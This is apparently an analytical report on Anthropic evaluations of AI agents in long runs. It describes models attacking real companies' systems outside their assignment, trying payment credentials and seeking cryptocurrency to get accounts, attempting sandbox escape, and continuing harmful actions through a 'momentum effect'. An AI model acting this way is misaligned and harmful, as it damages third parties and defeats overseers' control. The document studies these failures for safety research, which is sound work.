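The question hardly arises for Opus 4.7, which said in 89% of its answers to follow-up questions that its target was a real company. It also said in 75% of answers that it had permission. It touched the company's system in about 69% of replays, but this fell to 23% when the researchers added a notice forbidding access, and to zero with a firmer note from the operator.

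None of the four models seems to have sought access to the outside world for its own sake. Mythos 5 came closest to Omohundro's bank-robbing chess robot. It tried payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to get the email address required to publish the package. When it found a free email service, it used that instead.

After accidentally cutting off its own target, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up. The command for ending the task didn't work because of a fault in the set-up, and the model tried seven more times during the run. An agent that wanted to keep its new access would have had little reason to quit. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run and offered it a way to quit without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of finding that its target had gone down. This is good evidence that both models were stuck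 with a task they couldn't finish and had not adopted a larger one.

Anthropic made these judgements about its own models, and other AI models did much of the grading. The company has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

### What persistence adds

The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. A longer run can make an agent more likely to overstep even if its aim and skill stay the same. If an agent has a 1% chance each hour of starting something outside its task, it will do so at least once in about 10% of 10-hour runs and 29% of 34-hour runs.

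Once an agent has started acting outside its test, its earlier actions may lead it to continue. Anthropic replayed points near Mythos 5's harmful actions with a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three turns since. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the internal model and Opus 4.7. The stock-trading agents similarly kept copying their earlier behaviour after their goal had changed.

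Shortening the history may weaken the effect. As Mythos 5's run went on, it admitted less and less often under questioning that it might be affecting real systems, until the rate was close to zero. The rate jumped to about 40% after the software replaced its history with a summary for the second time. However, this was a single run, and the first summary hadn't helped.

Persistence also gives an agent more chances to stop. The internal model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, but in replays from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if whatever made it continue the first time would make it continue again, the extra actions would hardly help. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

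### Why a rise from one model to the next can mislead

Suppose a tester puts two models through the same simulated exercise. The more capable model completes an attack on targets outside its assignment in 30% of runs, and the other does so in 6%.

It would be easy to conclude that the more capable model had become more ambitious. But a completed attack requires both a willingness to try and the skill to succeed:

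share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

If both models tried in 40% of runs, and the more capable one succeeded in 75% of its attempts and the other in 15%, they would succeed in 30% and 6% of runs despite being equally willing to try. If both models succeeded whenever they tried, the same gap would come entirely from a difference in willingness. Researchers would have to count the attempts to tell these cases apart.

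Even a difference in willingness could come from the models' training, or from one model being more confident that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic's results are evidence against a simple link between a model's ability and how often it acts outside its tests. Anthropic built simulated exercises that a model could complete only by going outside its assignment, and an automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, the more capable Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and Opus 5 in 31%. The two newer models took such actions only after correctly writing that the environment was fake. In a separate set of tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get past its sandbox in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

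Anthropic came closer to isolating a cause with a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. It made each step easy so that the result would depend more on willingness than on skill. None of the eight ordinary models attacked, including Claude Opus 4.8. A variant of Opus 4.8 trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking attacked in 38% of runs (with an uncertainty range of about 26% to 52%). The two versions presumably had similar abilities, so the training is the more likely cause, as in Anthropic's earlier work on how cheating spreads to other misconduct. But the attack was the only way to get the flag, so the variant may have attacked only to finish its task.
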